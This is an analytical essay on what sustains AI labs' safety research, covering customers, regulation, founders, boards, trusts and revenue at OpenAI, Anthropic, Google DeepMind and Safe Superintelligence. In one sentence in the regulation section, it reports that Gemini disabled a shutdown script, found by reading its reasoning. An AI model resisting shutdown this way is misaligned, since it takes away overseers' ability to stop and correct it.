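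At first, Anthropic seemed to gain customers from the dispute. Claude passed ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026). Among businesses that use Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic rose from 24.4 to 30.6 percent in March, the month of the designation, and in April Anthropic overtook OpenAI by 34.4 to 32.3 percent (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026)). The dispute did not start this growth, since Anthropic had already made a record gain in February, but it does show that a public fight with the government need not drive businesses away.

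This is the best evidence that a principled image can attract customers, at least among people choosing a phone app. But Anthropic got the attention by refusing a contract term, which it could have done without an interpretability team.

### What the rules require

Regulators can create demand for safety work more directly, by making it compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new frontier models and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to similar frameworks, tests for severe risks and incident reports.

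OpenAI's Preparedness team and its counterparts were already doing most of these things. The rules make it harder for labs to drop such work, though SB 53 leaves much of a framework's content to the company that writes it. Neither set of rules requires a lab to fund interpretability or to study the alignment of systems that do not exist yet, so a lab could close all its long-horizon teams and still comply.

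Incident reports may create some demand for interpretability, because investigators have to find out why a model acted as it did. They can often do this now by reading the model's written reasoning, as Google DeepMind did when Gemini disabled a shutdown script. If that reasoning becomes less reliable, as Lindsey expects, a lab that has to explain an incident may need tools for examining the model's internals. Those tools would still have to work on current models, so the demand would favour the near-term work that both interpretability teams have already turned to.

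Rules requiring companies to explain individual AI decisions, like those for mortgage lenders, would help interpretability more, but that demand has not yet funded much research.

### Trust and hostility in government

A lab may also want to shape the rules. Lansing (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, and endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. Its reputation for safety probably made the endorsement more useful to the bill's supporters. But Anthropic also told investors that it had backed political groups and expected to continue. Research is therefore only one way it seeks influence, and money may work faster than research does.

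There is little evidence that the research itself earns a lab standing. Edgy Optimist's *AI, at a Crossroads* describes Chris Olah speaking from the same dais as the pope. His research may have helped get him there, but so may his position as a co-founder of a famous company. OpenAI's grant to Britain's Alignment Project may be another example, since it supports long-term research and also pleases a government, but OpenAI's motives are unknown.

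Anthropic's research did not protect it in Washington. Trump attacked Dario Amodei in a September post, calling him a "perfect little angel". Stanciuc lists other problems that Anthropic described to investors, including the possible return of export controls and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

The FTC's inquiry is weaker evidence of political backlash than it looks. The agency subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, but Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. So Anthropic did not attract the inquiry simply by being different from other AI companies. The inquiry may affect safety staff in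 a similar way to SB 53, since a company under investigation needs good records of its tests and incidents.

### Which research could these payoffs sustain?

| Research | Value to customers | Value with regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release, monitoring, incident investigations | fewer expensive failures | helps to meet legal duties |
| Interpretability | reassurance, and some use in audits | may help to explain incidents |
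| Debate and other work on supervising future systems | none evident | goodwill at most |
| Policy research on whether the lab is ready for AGI | might alarm them | could help officials and embarrass the lab |

Customers and regulators could sustain the work in the first row without help from founders or a board. They could also support part of the second row, mainly the audits and the results that make good publicity. They give a lab almost no reason to fund the work in the third row, and some reason to avoid the work in the fourth.

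A company may be able to keep a reputation for safety without doing much research, at least for a while. Customers cannot see how many people work on a problem or how much compute they get, and they don't seem to follow policy changes closely either. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic still had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $183 billion in September 2025, and removed it when it was worth $380 billion. The blogger does not claim that the rising valuation caused the change. But sales kept growing, so Anthropic evidently did not lose enough customers over the change to matter.

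A lab can gain only so much from merely appearing to do safety research. Outside researchers can check published results, as Neel Nanda did with the Jacobian lens, and employees who think the work is a sham can resign and say so. An incident can also quickly ruin the lab's image, although the research most likely to prevent one is testing and monitoring, not a theory of superhuman systems.

A lab that only wanted a good image could keep a few well-known researchers and publish one striking result a year. Anthropic's interpretability team has done far more, including much technical work that few customers would ever read. Reputation may now make the team easier to justify, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic started the work before it had customers or why it has done so much of it.

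## Did founders and governance protect programmes better than revenue did?

Founders' support protected programmes better than formal rules did, and revenue explains the timing of the closures poorly. Founder support and governance are easy to confuse because founders usually write the rules. A programme protected by a founder's belief should last as long as that founder holds power, while one protected by governance should last even under managers who would rather close it, because a board, charter or share structure stops them.

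OpenAI is the best test of the claim about governance, because on paper its board had more power over the business than almost any other board in the industry.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Until October 2025 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Investors could not elect its board, and the directors' legal duty was to the mission. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

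On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the authority to do so, but they could not make the staff work for his replacement. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The dismissal also put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares, from which many employees stood to gain and which valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

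An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), so the crisis was not a clean contest between safety and profit. The directors were not trying to rescue Superalignment, and they damaged it by accident because Ilya Sutskever lost his influence as a result of the failed vote.

The nonprofit had the same legal powers after the crisis as before it. Its new directors could have told Altman to keep the Superalignment team in May 2024, or AGI Readiness that October, but OpenAI closed both. The board's members had changed, which suggests that who sat on the board mattered more than its legal powers.

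The board's powers were also poorly suited to protecting Superalignment. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but the team was losing disputes over processors, which managers settled every quarter. To protect it, the directors would have had to set part of the research budget themselves or write the 20 percent pledge into a binding document. Dismissing the chief executive over a refused request for chips would have been out of proportion, and their decision to dismiss him over a larger matter had just been reversed.

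### The 2025 restructuring and the word "safely"

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 percent of the shares. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can still appoint and remove every director of the business. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) describes the nonprofit as giving up 74 percent of its control, but that figure measures ownership.

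The agreement also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 RLHF paper, joined that board in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote. Many other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

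These are stronger safeguards than OpenAI had in 2023, but they apply to releases and safety procedures. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment about four months after the agreement, a decision that didn't involve a release. The committee might have had more power over Preparedness, because that team ran the tests and the committee can require changes to safety procedures. OpenAI still divided the team's work among subject leaders in July 2026.

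The safeguards may not be permanent either. A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement has attracted more attention than it deserves as an explanation, because it came too late to have hurt the two teams that OpenAI closed in 2024. The change appeared in the company's tax filing for 2024, released in November 2025. When the teams closed, OpenAI was still promising AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its most recent filings, and the word did not help them. Gioino writes that every earlier filing had contained "safely", but the texts she reproduces show it only in those for 2022 and 2023. Earlier versions used the phrase "safe AI technology" instead.

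In the same filing, OpenAI removed another phrase that bears more directly on research with no product to sell. Since its first filing, it had described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Those words had been inaccurate for some time before OpenAI deleted them. In October 2024, investors had put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI restructured.

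### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its S-1, its directors must consider the people the company affects as well as profit and its stated purpose. This lets them fund unprofitable research but does not require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so a research team that lost its budget could not sue on those grounds.

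Two further arrangements determine who the directors are. The first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, which Anthropic created in 2023. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors with the right incentives for decisions whose effects reach far beyond the company. The second is the founders' special share, which dates from the stock market listing in November 2026.

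| Holder | Power | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes four of the seven directors | no authority over daily management or strategy |
| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of most shareholder votes, including the election of the other three directors | a majority of them must agree; the share lapses once fewer than three have remained for 90 days |
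| Employees other than the founders | votes on a few matters | no vote on ordinary business |
| Public shareholders | the other 49.9% | they cannot outvote the founders |

If the founders cannot agree, their share is voted the same way as the ordinary shares, so other shareholders would decide. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. Together, the founders therefore own roughly a tenth of it. If they keep their pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares, they will own about 2 percent and still have 50.1 percent of the votes.

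The trust is weaker than its four seats suggest. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), it can stop company decisions. But it can do so only through the directors it picks, because Anthropic gives it no authority over management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). The trust does get advance notice of some decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

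The trust has also rarely had its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the board as it stood on 7 October. The trust had filled three of its four seats, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative held the other three seats. The board was therefore evenly split, and Dario Amodei had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust had appointed its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, only on 14 April, so its appointees had outnumbered the others for less than seven weeks before October.

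Critics had long suspected that shareholders could overrule or abolish the trust, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised Anthropic for not publishing the terms. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees, whom the trust is supposed to watch, can now overrule it by acting together.

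Once the founders have gone, their special share will lapse and the trust will have the most influence over who sits on the board. Directors will also serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It is unclear how the trust would treat long-horizon research. Its four trustees in late October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

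### The rules came after the research

Neither the trust nor extra votes for the founders can explain why Anthropic's interpretability programme survived its first years. The work began in 2021, two years before Anthropic created the trust. The founders had no extra votes while the programme grew. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which revealed the plan for special shares in August 2026, noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before.

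The founders had informal power instead. Dario Amodei ran the company, Chris Olah led the interpretability research, and investors knew what both wanted to do when they invested. That was enough to protect the research while everyone agreed. The special share matters only if shareholders object, and there is little sign that they objected to interpretability before the listing.

In one important case, the founders gave up a formal protection themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control, whatever its rivals did. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the change in a list of Anthropic's failings. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei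 replied that the new version was necessary for flexibility.

Amodei also listed decisions that he said had hurt the company, including strict filters on biology questions and support for California's SB 53. He argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards more effectively from the frontier. On that view, a promise to stop even if competitors continue could defeat its own purpose. The argument is coherent, but it would justify dropping almost any commitment that slows the company.

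The trust did not prevent the change in February, though its appointees did not yet have a majority on the board. Interpretability research continued under the same founders, although no rule protected it. Anthropic kept what its founders still wanted and dropped a written commitment they had come to see as a mistake.

### Google DeepMind failed to get a charter of its own

DeepMind's founders wanted formal protection too. For years after Google bought the company in 2014, they negotiated for a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use, partly because they did not think a single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that April.

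DeepMind stayed an ordinary subsidiary with no trust or special share, so Google can reorganise it at will, as it did in 2023 and again in 2026. Yet its alignment team grew quickly, while OpenAI, with a nonprofit board in charge, starved Superalignment of resources and then closed it. If governance were what protected long-horizon research, DeepMind's should have been the most vulnerable of the three labs'.

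The team's survival is the strongest evidence that safety research can be protected without formal control. Google's wealth could also explain it, though wealth does not always protect such research. Safety-minded founders might have protected it even better with a charter. If Demis Hassabis's successors cut the research on debate, the failure of the 2021 negotiations will look more serious than it does now.

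### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case of founders protecting safety research. Ilya Sutskever started it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. They said that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, that the company would sell nothing before then, and that this business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

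Investors gave Safe Superintelligence $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, the second time at a valuation of $32 billion. Daniel Gross left for Meta that summer, and Ilya Sutskever became chief executive. The company had released no product by November 2025. That month, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that going straight to superintelligence was still the default plan, but that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually.

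The company shows that a famous founder can raise billions with no revenue. But its investors may have the same motive Leopold Aschenbrenner described, since a safe superintelligence would be worth a great deal to its owner. Sutskever controls the company and believes in its goal, but it is so secretive that outsiders cannot check what it has produced or tell how much of its research is about safety and how much is about making AI more capable.

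Early Anthropic was in a similar position, since investors paid for its first interpretability research before it had anything to sell. A founder without revenue can therefore protect research only while investors are willing to wait and the money lasts.

### Do closures follow the money?

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. It passed $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic started from a smaller base and grew faster, with revenue rising from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

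| Event | Annualised revenue of the company | Fundraising or restructuring | Loss of a sponsor or leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes Superalignment, May 2024 | $2–6 billion | no new round | Sutskever had lost his influence six months earlier; Leike resigned that week |
| OpenAI closes AGI Readiness, October 2024 | near $6 billion | $6.6 billion raised that month | Brundage left |
| OpenAI closes Mission Alignment, early 2026 | over $20 billion | recapitalised four months earlier | none |
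| OpenAI divides Preparedness's work, July 2026 | about $30 billion | preparing to sell shares | head of safety systems leaving |
| Anthropic's interpretability team announces new priorities, December 2026 | about $68 billion | listed two weeks earlier | none |

Revenue growth cannot explain the timing of the events, because revenue rose before every one of them and also in all the months when nothing happened. It does not explain the difference between the companies either. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year and its interpretability programme continued, while OpenAI's roughly tripled from 2023 to 2024 and two of its long-horizon teams closed.

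Fundraising seems to match the timing better, since four of the five events happened near a large deal. But Superalignment, the most important of the closures, did not, and from late 2024 OpenAI was nearly always raising money or changing its structure, so events there could fall near a deal by chance. Anthropic's interpretability team had been changing direction for a year before the listing. The condition on the $6.6 billion is more interesting than the dates because investors used money to change the rules of governance. Where that happens, governance is itself subject to commercial pressure and cannot be a separate protection against it.

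The idea that programmes close when they lose their sponsor fits the two closures of 2024 and the long survival of research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the founders stayed. It does not fit Mission Alignment, which OpenAI closed while Altman, a founder who had announced the team, was firmly in charge. Arguing that he no longer believed in the team would be circular, because the closure is the only evidence that he changed his mind.

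Testing the founder explanation requires evidence of founders' beliefs that is independent of what happened to their safety teams. For some founders there is plenty. The founders of Anthropic and DeepMind cared about AI safety before they had any product for it to help, and Sutskever started a company with nothing to sell but safety. Altman's views are harder to judge. In May 2024 he and Greg Brockman stressed rigorous testing, but they also promised to keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales". On this evidence, founders' beliefs explain the programmes' fates better than governance or revenue does, though the evidence comes from three labs and a small start-up.

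No lab has yet had to decide whether to keep funding its founders' favourite research while sales fall, because no lab's sales have fallen for long. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, and the same question applies to research budgets. Anthropic's cash protects it against a fall in sales better than most labs. It sold 956 million new shares at $83 each in an offering that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026; Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). That adds about $79 billion, before fees, to the $131 billion Mowshowitz says it already had.

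He also puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about four times that sum. With their 50.1 percent, the founders can outvote any shareholder who wants to close the interpretability team to save money, but that gives them no power over a supplier whose bill is due.
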